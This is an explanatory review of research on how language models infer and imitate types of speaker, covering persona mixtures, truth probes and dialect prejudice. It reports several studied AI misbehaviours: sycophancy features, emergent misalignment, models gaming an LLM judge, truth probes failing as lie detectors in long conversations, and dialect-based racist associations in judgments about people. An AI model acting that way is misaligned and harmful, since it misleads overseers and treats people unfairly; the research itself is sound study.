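# How Language Models Represent and Imitate Types of Speaker

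## How predicting text leads a model to represent its author

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To generate text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Developers train the model on a vast collection of documents, most of them written by people, by adjusting its internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probability. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model.

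During pre-training, nobody tells the model who wrote each document, but the author strongly affects what comes next. "The best remedy for a cold is" continues differently in a pharmacist's column than on a homeopath's blog, and the preceding paragraphs usually show which of the two it is. Training favours models that use such clues because they predict better. The model therefore forms expectations about types of speaker. A type is any group of speakers or agents who share traits, such as conservatives, nurses, villains or AI systems. A persona is the set of traits that a model attributes to the speaker whose words it is producing.

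### The mixture formula

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model can learn to represent properties of authors from text alone. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, follow him and write the prediction as a mixture over hidden states of the author, such as emotions, beliefs and goals. With a list of types in place of their continuous range of states, the formula reads

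$$p(w \mid x) = \sum_{t} p(t \mid x)\; p(w \mid t, x)$$

where $x$ is the text so far, $w$ is a candidate for the next word and $t$ runs over the types of author. The factor $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that an author of type $t$ wrote the text so far. The factor $p(w \mid t, x)$ is the probability that such an author would write $w$ next. Suppose the earlier paragraphs make the pharmacist 90% likely, and suppose that a pharmacist would continue with "rest" 30% of the time and a homeopath 5% of the time. Then "rest" should get 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 27.5%.

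This is a mathematical truism for any text and any way of sorting authors. It becomes a claim about language models only when their predictions shift as if they were keeping track of $p(t \mid x)$. The reason to expect such shifts is how training scores predictions. The penalty for each word is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that the average penalty at each position can't fall below the uncertainty that remains after taking all the earlier text into account. A model reaches this minimum only if its probabilities equal the true ones. When documents come from separate sources, the true probabilities change as the opening words reveal the source, so a model that ignores those words incurs a larger average penalty later in the document. One of the paper's toy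 collections has two disconnected parts, one about Harry Potter and the other about Willy Wonka.

The argument's strength is that it does not depend on the network's design. However, it applies only to well-trained models and to text like their training data. It also constrains only the model's predictions, so determining whether anything inside the model corresponds to "the author" requires examining the model's internals.

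### An encyclopedia by three types of author

Andreas looked for this in a world small enough to control completely. It consists of simple propositions, such as "cats are mammals" or "elephants are not small", and three types of author. A-type authors believe a set of propositions A, B-type authors believe a different set B, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Together they write an encyclopedia. Each article has one author, drawn at random with equal odds for the three types, who lists ten propositions from their own beliefs.

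He generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small network on them, an LSTM, which reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The articles had markers for their beginning and end but no information about the author. He then had the trained network generate new articles. 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. Most of the network's articles therefore don't contradict themselves, even though the encyclopedia as a whole does. If the network had reproduced the training mix exactly, each share would be very close to a third. The small surplus of mixed articles could come from occasional errors, since a single B proposition turns an A-type article into an O-type one, but it could also be chance.

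Next, Andreas examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. He trained a linear probe on the activations at the fifth token of each article. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict a property. He used a simple classifier because it mostly detects information the network already represents, whereas a more powerful one might compute the author's type itself. On new articles, the probe classified the author's type correctly 98% of the time.

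The paper does not compare the 98% with a theoretical best. The following calculation of that best is an addition to Andreas's work and needs more assumptions than his, which is only that B is not the same set as A. The calculation also assumes that the two sets have no proposition in common and are equally large, that authors draw each proposition independently, and that each proposition is one token. An A-type author then always writes A propositions, a B-type author never does, and an O-type author does so half the time. Five A propositions in a row are therefore 32 times as likely from an A-type author as from an O-type author, and impossible from a B-type author, so the author is A-type with probability 32/33. The mixture formula then gives the chance that the next proposition also comes from A.

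| A propositions read so far, with none from B | Probability of an A-type author | Probability that the next proposition is from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 17/18 |
| 5 | 32/33 | 65/66 |

After reading five propositions, an ideal observer would guess type A if all five came from set A, type B if all five came from set B, and type O if they came from both. This observer errs only when an O-type author draws the first five from a single set, which occurs in 2 of 32 cases. O-type authors write a third of the articles, so the observer is wrong in 1/48 of documents and right in 97.9%. On these assumptions, the probe's measured accuracy of 98% is about as high as any reader could achieve, and its errors reflect real ambiguity in the articles. Overlap between the sets would lower this ceiling, and drawing without repetition from small sets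 would raise it, so the close match is encouraging but not a confirmation.

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Andreas averaged the activations over A-type articles, set the network's starting state to that average, and had it generate text. Although nobody had trained the network to respond to such control, it produced A-type text in 89% of samples and O-type text in the rest.

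### What Andreas claimed, and his limits on it

Andreas drew two claims from this and from earlier experiments on real text. The first is that, while predicting words, models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of agents mentioned in it. The second is that these representations then shape what the model writes, much as a person's state of mind shapes what the person writes. The 98% probe result is evidence about the first claim, and the 89% control result is evidence about the second.

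His clearest example from real text is a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One activation tracked whether a review was favourable and predicted a simplified good-or-bad rating with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that activation at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or hostile reviews accordingly.

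Andreas notes that the experiments, all in English, show models representing only narrow slices of an author's state, not beliefs or goals in general. Models must infer that state without labels, and such learning often settles on wrong values. A person's full beliefs and aims would not fit into the few thousand tokens that a 2022 model could take in at once, and a fixed amount of computation per word is a poor substitute for the open-ended search that planning can require. He also gives samples that no coherent author would write. In one, a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before her mother died recalls that her mother always made it for her. The argument does not make the model itself an agent with opinions. The encyclopedia network imitates authors who have views on whether elephants are small, but it has no view of its own.

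Much of the idea's present vocabulary comes from two other texts. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) distinguished the simulator, the predictive model, from the simulacra, the characters that appear in the text it generates. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) described a chatbot as playing a distribution of characters that narrows as the dialogue goes on. It compared the chatbot to a player of twenty questions who never settles on an object. If asked for the answer twice, the player may name two different objects, each consistent with all the earlier replies.

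### Evidence from other models

A classifier for the encyclopedia only has to pick one of three hidden types. A stricter test is whether a network represents the exact probabilities that an ideal observer would hold. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on strings of letters from random processes whose hidden states they had defined. For one process with three hidden states, the ideal observer's probabilities after all possible strings form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. A linear map from 64 activations reproduced the fractal. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled the probabilities among the strings.

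Another of their processes contained strings that lead to the same prediction for the next letter but different predictions for later ones. The network represented these strings differently. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched differences in the next-letter probabilities (R² = 0.31). Although this result also comes from toy data, it matters for representing authors because much of what distinguishes one author from another will not show in the very next word.

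The evidence for full-sized language models is less direct. According to *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in 2025 that probes could recover gender, race and socioeconomic status from indirect cues. Their best score was 0.995, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the mixture idea on behaviour. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions with the answers that a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist would give, then asked whether it would say various statements. With only two "types", the target persona and everything else, the formula predicts that the model's answers should change slowly at first, then abruptly, then level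 off. The fitted formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data, averaged over five personas. Because the fit has free parameters, it supports the shape of the formula more than any particular explanation of what happens inside the model.

The same study used steering, which generalises Andreas's intervention. An experimenter averages a model's activations on texts that show a trait, then subtracts the average on texts that do not, to get a direction $d$. Adding a multiple of $d$ to the activations, so that $v$ becomes $v + m \cdot d$, should make the trait stronger in the output if $d$ represents that trait.

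Unlike probes and steering, sparse autoencoders do not require someone to choose the trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that decomposes a model's activations into a very large number of directions, only a few of which are active on any one text. A person can tell what many of these directions, called features, represent by reading the texts that activate them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites work by Templeton and colleagues (2024) on features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features were strongly active on passages where humans display those traits, and injecting them into a chatbot's activations made the chatbot display the traits too.

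### From the base model to the Assistant

Few people use base models, because developers turn them into assistants through post-training before release. Part of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Other stages reward answers that people or other AI systems prefer. A post-trained model's default persona is called the Assistant. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, the Assistant is one of the many characters that the language model learned to produce in pre-training.

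Kang and colleagues argue that after post-training, the text so far still indicates what the speaker wants but has much less influence on the personality the model gives that speaker. They had seven open-weight base models and their post-trained versions write the human user's next turn in English conversations. In a trip-planning task, a person with a list of private preferences answered a greeting with a greeting, as did a base model. The post-trained version answered with a preference for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, post-trained versions stated an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

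Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a set of generated turns matches a set of human ones. Their post-trained versions scored much lower. Post-training did not always make models worse, though. For example, the Qwen2.5 models got no worse at reproducing the order in which people ask, inform and confirm. But base models drift off topic and lose track of a speaker's aims in long conversations.

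Post-training can also change how a model uses what it represents. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. Probes separated human-written German texts from AI-written ones well, but when the models were asked whether a text came from a human or an AI, they answered badly and often got the two backwards. On average, post-training made these answers worse. But it helped with judging whether negated statements were true. Probes detected the truth almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models failed to use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected that. A successful probe for "nurse" or "conservative" therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's words will reflect what the probe detects.

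Most studies of types use post-trained models and set the speaker with a persona prompt, an instruction that tells the model whom to speak as, which might list age, sex and party. Kang and colleagues note that countless people fit such a list, so two runs with the same prompt may produce two speakers who disagree about everything the list leaves out. They do not count this variation as an error, and a faithful portrayal of a type depends on it.

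### Three standards for a portrayal

Fidelity is how closely a portrayal matches what the real person, group or written character says or does. A portrayal of a type can match the type's typical answer, the spread of answers among its members, or which answers tend to occur together in the same member.

In an invented trade union, 60% of members favour a higher minimum wage, 60% favour rent control, and 55% favour both. A model that always answers yes to both questions gives the most common answers but leaves out every member who would answer no. A model that answers yes to each question independently 60% of the time matches the level of support for each policy, but not how often members hold the two views together. It produces a union in which 48% of members favour only one of the policies, compared with 10% of the actual members.

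The encyclopedia shows the same gap. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, a network that learned only how often each proposition occurs, and drew ten at random, would match every frequency but keep to a single set in only about one article in 500. Andreas's network did so in 64% of its articles because it had learned which propositions go together.

Researchers have begun to test these properties separately. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares models with the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, first on the distribution of answers to each question and then on the correlations between questions. Its baseline for the correlations keeps the distribution of average answers to each question but removes the links between questions, so a model gets no credit on this second test for matching percentages alone. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas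 for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), earlier studies consistently found too little variance in simulated samples, and more recent ones also found wrong correlations. Simulated philosophers, for instance, held views that fit together too neatly. Over-determination, which means treating group membership as more predictive of a person's answers than it is among real people, would produce both faults.

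Kang and colleagues suggest why correlations are the hardest part. The training text contains plenty of evidence about how often a kind of person uses a word, but less about how such a person describes themselves on one trait. Evidence about how two self-descriptions go together in the same kind of person is rarer still, and there are far more pairs to learn. They offer this as intuition, without an experiment to test it.

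### Plausible and accurate

A portrayal is plausible if a reader with no record of the real speaker would accept it, and accurate if it matches the record. A stereotype can be very plausible because it is what the reader expects, which is also why people checking by eye tend to miss it.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, built their study around this difference. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in a 68-question survey on work. The models got the direction of the relationships between attitudes right. But a simple classifier could tell every simulated sample from the human one, with a median score of 0.99 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. One sign was that each simulated employee kept to a narrower part of the answer scale: the standard deviation across a single respondent's answers was 0.79, against 1.19 for a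 real one. (This is spread within one person's questionnaire, which is a different thing from the spread between members of a type.)

The difference also matters for how researchers grade free text. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. A judge that sees one answer at a time can assess only whether that answer looks right. Kang and colleagues discuss a Turing test in which judges, shown a person and a GPT model side by side, took the model for the human 70% of the time. The figure would have been 50% if the two were indistinguishable, so the judges could evidently tell them apart but usually mistook which was human. A model that always gives the most human-seeming reply will be picked as the human more often than real people are, because real people also give odd replies. For the same reason,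 a population of such models would look nothing like a population of humans.

Language models can be poor at recognising AI-written text, even when they wrote it themselves. In a pilot study, Laubrock showed four commercial models a set of chat messages that two of them had written. Whatever the wording of the prompt, none of the four labelled more than 16% of the messages as AI-written, and the two that had written them recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own. A judge's score is not safe to train on even when the judge has a real human answer for comparison, though the comparison should help. Kang and colleagues cite a finding that models trained to score well with a judge later assigned lower probability to what the humans had said.

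## Truthful and untruthful sources

By 2023, several teams had found that they could read from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, even though its training documents carry no labels for truth. A model can learn to continue both a pharmacist's column and a homeopath's blog, so one might expect it to answer a question with whichever claim appeared most often in its training data. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models become able to distinguish true statements from false ones by learning about types of source.

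### The hypothesis

No source is right about everything, so to tell true from false across many subjects, a model has to connect sources that are each right about different things. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it can do this because reliable sources resemble each other. For example, they tend to write formally and agree on certain facts.

The paper describes the training text as the product of two steps. A persona, written $\lambda$, generates agents, and each agent, written $\theta$, generates text. An agent is a single source, such as the BBC, with its own beliefs and style. A persona in this sense is what a cluster of agents has in common, so it corresponds to what the previous section called a type. Applying the earlier mixture formula at both levels (a step the paper leaves out) gives

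$$p(w \mid x) = \sum_{\lambda} p(\lambda \mid x) \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid \lambda, x)\; p(w \mid \theta, x)$$

The upper level makes a source's reliability on one subject evidence of its reliability on others. Suppose that half of all sources are truthful and make correct claims 90% of the time on any subject, while the other half are correct 10% of the time. If an unknown source says something correct about vaccines, the probability that it is truthful rises from 50% to 90%. The probability that its next claim, about the climate, is correct rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If reliability on one subject were unrelated to reliability on another, the probability that the climate claim is correct would stay at 50%.

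The hypothesis is that models infer from the context whether the speaker belongs to a truthful or untruthful group, represent this in their activations and write accordingly. A further part of the hypothesis is that they can do this only if the truthful sources in the training text have features in common. Joshi and colleagues use "untruthful text" to mean plausible errors that people have published, such as the claim by the conspiracy website InfoWars that contaminants in COVID vaccines trigger cancer. They exclude errors that a model makes up.

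### Predicting and changing Alpaca's truthfulness

The experiments on real text are dated. They used Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model from 2023, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, such as the belief that blood type affects personality.

Joshi and colleagues recorded Alpaca's activations while it processed each question, then used a language model called GPT-judge to label its answer as truthful or not. They trained linear probes to predict the label from the question alone. The best probe, at layer 17, scored about 65% on weighted F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Probes of the instruction that preceded every question performed at chance, and scores rose as the probes covered more of the question. Including the answer raised the score only a little.

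Alpaca answered 39% of the test questions truthfully. On the measure that gave the probes 65%, random guessing would therefore score slightly over 50%, and always predicting an untruthful answer would score about 46%. In plain accuracy, the probes reached roughly 70%, compared with 61% for always predicting an untruthful answer. The probes could therefore predict to some extent from the question whether the answer would be truthful, but they were often wrong.

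In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of TruthfulQA, using either the truthful or the untruthful answers, and tested it on the remaining 164 questions. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality should not help with a question about the weather. As controls, they fine-tuned Alpaca on the same number of examples from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-answering datasets. They also tested every version on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, BigBench. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers with 95% confidence intervals.

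| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 ± 7.4 | 31.7 ± 7.1 | 54.2 ± 10.7 |
| Truthful answers | 74.4 ± 6.6 | 58.0 ± 7.5 | 59.4 ± 10.5 |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8 ± 4.5 | 6.7 ± 3.8 | 30.7 ± 9.9 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 ± 6.5 | 15.2 ± 5.4 | 45.3 ± 10.7 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 ± 7.4 | 21.3 ± 6.2 | 49.2 ± 10.7 |

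On TruthfulQA, the effect of fine-tuning was large in both directions, and the controls show that it didn't come from practice at answering questions. The effect held when the researchers left a category, such as the specialised subjects, out of the fine-tuning. A fifth of the data worked as well as four fifths, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning selects a truthful persona the model already has.

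BigBench gives much weaker support. Truthful fine-tuning raised the score by only 5 points, and the two confidence intervals overlap across most of their range, so the true gain may be zero. Untruthful fine-tuning did carry over to BigBench, lowering the score by more than 23 points. A model that had become more truthful in general should have improved more clearly on this second set of misconceptions.

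### Other explanations for the Alpaca results

One simple explanation is that truthful fine-tuning taught Alpaca to say no. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain false presuppositions and that "no" is often the correct answer. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of the benchmark, found that 25% of its true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could get 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions.

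The decision tree's score does not transfer directly to Alpaca, which wrote its own answers. Some shortcuts, such as picking the odd one out, work only when a model sees all the options, as *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* explains. But a habit of contradicting the question would also help with free answers, and a model could learn it without representing a truthful speaker. The habit would take few examples to learn and would carry over to held-out categories, which matches what Joshi and colleagues observed. It might help less on BigBench, whose questions come from a different source.

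The probe has a similar problem. A question such as "Which blood type makes people generous?" has a false premise, and a model that accepts it will answer untruthfully no matter whom it imitates. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe probably detects style or false premises. They ruled out topic as the only cue because the probe beat chance within five of the six largest categories, although it did much better on economics than on stereotypes.

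The probe might also have measured confidence. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, taken at the end of a trivia question, before the model answered. The probes predicted whether the answer would be correct, and they also worked on other sets of factual questions. The probe score tended to be low when models replied "I don't know", so the same direction also captures confidence. Joshi and colleagues chose trivia questions as a control because they rarely have a popular false answer and so should give a model little reason to infer an untruthful speaker. If probes can predict correctness on trivia questions too, predicting it on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that the model has identified a type of speaker.

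### Arithmetic with two sets of beliefs

In real text, truth is hard to separate from style, topic and difficulty, so Joshi and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which they controlled how often each agent was truthful. Each document is an equation preceded by an agent's name, and each operator has a true reading and a false one. For example, the true reading of op(3, 2) might be addition, giving 5, and the false reading subtraction, giving 1. Truthful agents use the true reading 80 to 100% of the time, and untruthful agents use it at most 20% of the time. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on these equations.

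They began with a probing experiment on four agents and 8 to 20 operators. In one version of the data, two agents were truthful on every operator and two were untruthful on every operator. In the other, each agent was truthful on a different set of operators, so there was no truthful cluster. After training the network, they trained probes at the equals sign to predict whether its answer would be true. They trained the probes on half of the operators and tested them on the other half. The probes' scores were higher and varied less when the data contained a truthful cluster.

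This matches the hypothesis but doesn't test it strictly, because the same result could occur even if the network hadn't grouped any agents together. When the data contain a cluster, an agent who is truthful on half of the operators is also truthful on the rest, so a probe can succeed by detecting the agent's name. Without a cluster, an agent's truthfulness on one half doesn't predict its truthfulness on the other, so the probe can't generalize.

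A further experiment does require grouping. It has seven agents, A to G, and four operators with more complicated readings. For op1, the true reading adds the first digit of $x + 4$ to the first digit of $2y$, and the false reading adds the last digit of $2y$ to the first two digits of $x$. For $x = 23$ and $y = 41$, the answers are 10 and 25. The experiment went as follows:

1. The network saw A, B and C use all four operators. In the version with a truthful cluster, A and B were truthful throughout and C was untruthful throughout.
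2. It saw D, E, F and G use only the first three operators. D was untruthful on all of them, G was truthful on all of them, and E and F were mixed.
3. The researchers then asked for answers to op4 equations by D, E, F and G, and measured the probability that the network gave to the true answer.
4. They repeated this with data in which A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap.

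With a truthful cluster, the network treated G as truthful and D as untruthful on the operator for which it had seen no examples from them. Results for E and F varied much more across the ten repetitions. Without a cluster, there was no clear pattern, and the network produced false answers for G because the agent whose known beliefs most resembled G's happened to be wrong about op4.

Here the network had to treat G as the same kind of agent as A and B, as the mixture formula predicts. But the researchers chose at random which reading to call true, and the two readings were about equally hard to compute, so "true" here means only "what A and B say". The experiment shows how a model can extend a group's beliefs to a new member, and it would work equally well if the group shared an error. The network also received each agent's name as a token, whereas a real model must infer the source from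 the text.

Joshi and colleagues then tested whether the network identifies the type of agent and computes only that agent's answer, or computes both answers and chooses between them. They trained one probe to recover the true answer to op4 equations and another to recover the false one. Each probe predicted the first digit at which the two answers differ.

| Probe target | D (untruthful) | E | F | G (truthful) |
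|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 92.7% | 91.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Control for the true answer | 47.8% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| False answer | 96.4% | 94.7% | 90.8% | 79.3% |
| Control for the false answer | 24.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 23.9% |

The controls are answers to an unrelated operator. Both the true and the false answer are far easier to recover than the controls, whichever agent is speaking, so the network seems to compute both and select one. The false answer is harder to recover for G than for D, so the speaker still makes some difference. If large models work the same way, fine-tuning could make a model truthful by changing which answer it selects, without teaching it new facts.

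### Truth without a style

Shared style may not be essential to the hypothesis. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed that a network can learn to separate true from false without it, as long as true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones.

Their simplest documents contain two facts, such as France–Paris and Churchill–British. With probability $\rho$ both facts are correct, and otherwise random words replace both "Paris" and "British". A model that notices an error in the first fact can stop betting on the correct answer to the second. When there are very many possible words, this lowers the average penalty for the second answer by

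$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is a full bit if half of the documents are false, but only about 0.08 bits if 1% are. Even at 1%, a one-layer transformer learned the distinction. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training examples, and after about 7,500 batches a linear probe could suddenly tell true documents from false ones. At roughly the same time, the network became less confident of the correct second answer after a false first one.

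The model compares the fact in the text with the fact it has memorised. When the two match, parts of their representations cancel out, leaving a shorter vector. A later step rescales all vectors to the same length, which amplifies what remains and makes the next prediction sharper.

The pattern also appears in a full-sized model. After two false sentences about which languages people speak, Llama 3 8B was 4.55 times less likely to complete the next one correctly than after two true sentences. Shifting the model's activations in the direction from false to true made the correct answer more likely again, even though the false sentences remained in the prompt.

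The evidence that false statements cluster in real text is less convincing. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But "false" here describes an event that the text presents as not having happened, so an accurate report that a strike was called off would count. Clusters of such events do not show that some authors are less truthful than others.

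### When the speaker changes, does the truth change?

It is unclear what happens to a model's representation of a fact when the model speaks as someone who would deny it. The arithmetic network kept the true answer available for untruthful agents, but 2023 results on larger models were mixed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the context and wrongly when Bob's does. Probes trained on Alice's contexts still predicted the correct answers in Bob's. But in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), methods that look for truth without using labels sometimes found the opinion of a character in the text instead.

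Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this question on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B with ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five generic characters from past eras. For each speaker, they wrote 120 false statements that the speaker would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and 120 that the speaker would have rejected, on matching topics. They scaled their truth probes' scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

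Fine-tuning Llama on 300 in-character answers made it identify itself as the historical speaker 98% of the time, but the speaker's false beliefs rose only from 0.38 to 0.43 on the truth scale. True statements that the speaker would also have accepted scored 0.86. The false beliefs may have started as high as 0.38 because they sound plausible. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may partly respond to plausibility.

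They also tested how often the model would keep asserting these beliefs when challenged. They presented a claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned Llama maintained the speaker's false beliefs 14% of the time and the speaker's true ones 65% of the time. It often retracted the claim while still writing like the character.

More thorough character training gave different results. The researchers wrote a short description of each speaker's outlook, trained the model towards answers that followed it, and then trained it on self-descriptions in character. Llama now defended the false beliefs 62% of the time and denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The false beliefs moved up the truth scale by 0.12, still less than the 0.28 that Sturgeon and colleagues found for falsehoods about historical atrocities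 after emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning on bad advice changes a model's whole character.

For the truthful-persona hypothesis, these results separate what a speaker would endorse from what is true. The two appear to occupy different directions in the activations, almost exactly at right angles (cosine −0.003). A model can therefore use its expectations about Darwin to choose his words without changing its representation of light. Knowledge of who tends to be right may have helped the model learn the truth direction, but once learned, that direction doesn't simply follow the current speaker.

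Conversations can produce a much larger change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers. They included examples from an "opposite day" game, in which the model gives wrong answers on request, so that the probes would not merely detect the answer the user expected. They then gave Gemma existing conversations as if it had taken part in them.

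In one of these scripts, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Afterwards, the probe scored incorrect answers about chakras as more factual than correct ones. Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%, while on general science it fell only from 99% to 95%. In another script, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, and the representation swung back and forth as Gemma spoke for each side. Lampinen and colleagues see this as evidence of role-play, since a lasting change in knowledge would not reverse with every turn. Science-fiction stories that Gemma had supposedly written at a user's request caused far less change.

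Sturgeon and colleagues got nearly the same results when they placed their statements in the model's own turn, so the position of the statement probably doesn't explain the difference between the studies. The content of the context might explain it. The chakra conversation contains the model's own claims about chakras, whereas a prompt that introduces Darwin, or a list of facts about his life, need not mention the aether. The stories suggest that open pretence also matters. No experiment has varied these factors while keeping the model and statements the same. Lampinen and colleagues also tested only a handful of conversations.

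A truth probe that works on isolated statements can give the wrong reading in a long conversation, which is a serious problem for using it as a lie detector. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites the hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues as one reason to aim probes at personas instead. If behaviour depends on a persona that the model represents, such a probe may carry over to new situations better than one trained directly on the activations from a particular dataset.

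## What a model infers from a speaker's dialect

Grammar and spelling can suggest which community a writer belongs to, even when the text does not name its author. Researchers test what a model infers from these cues alone by keeping the content the same and changing the dialect.

### Matched guise probing

Sociolinguists developed the matched guise experiment for human listeners, who hear the same passage in two dialects or accents and judge the speaker's character each time. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to language models and called it matched guise probing.

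They used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each paired with a translation into Standardized American English (SAE). In one pair, bad dreams "be feelin too real" in the first version and "feel too real" in the second. The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mention race. For an adjective $x$, the association score is

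$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid v(a_i))}{P(x \mid v(s_i))}$$

where $a_i$ is an AAE tweet, $s_i$ is its translation and $v$ is the prompt around them. A positive score means that the model expects the adjective more after AAE.

In an invented example with two pairs, the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the first AAE tweet and 0.2% after its translation. For the second pair, it gives 0.3% both times. The log ratios are 0.69 and 0, so the score is their average, about 0.35, which corresponds to "lazy" being roughly 1.4 times as likely after AAE. Because the score is relative, it can rank adjectives even when all the differences in probability are tiny.

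The researchers also ran the test on unrelated AAE and SAE tweets, since people who write in different dialects often write about different things. The results were similar, and the figures below combine both versions.

### Adjectives, jobs and trials

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models released between 2019 and 2023. The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked the five words that best described an ethnic group. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models prompts that named the group as "Black" or "White". The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the strongest associations.

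| Source | Five strongest associations |
|---|---|
| People in 1933, group named | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People in 2012, group named | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT2, group named | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT2, AAE text | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT4, group named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
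| GPT4, AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' associations with AAE are more negative than any human stereotype of African Americans ever recorded in an experiment. The comparison is uneven because the people responded to the name of a group, while the models responded to tweets in AAE. People who read the same tweets might also choose harsher words. The models' lists agreed best with the human list from 1933, but the models didn't necessarily learn from old documents. The 1933 list begins with two insults, and the measure of agreement gives the most weight to the first words, so a list of insults will tend to agree with that list best.

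The dialect itself seems to cause the effect. Each of eight features of AAE, such as "finna" for the immediate future, produced stereotyped associations, and texts with more of them produced stronger associations. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the results.

The average association score for occupations was −0.046, so a typical occupation was about 4% less likely after text in AAE. Psychologist, professor and economist had the lowest scores, while cook, soldier, guard and jobs in music and comedy had some of the highest. Occupations that the models linked to AAE tended to have less prestige in a US survey, and the association score accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige.

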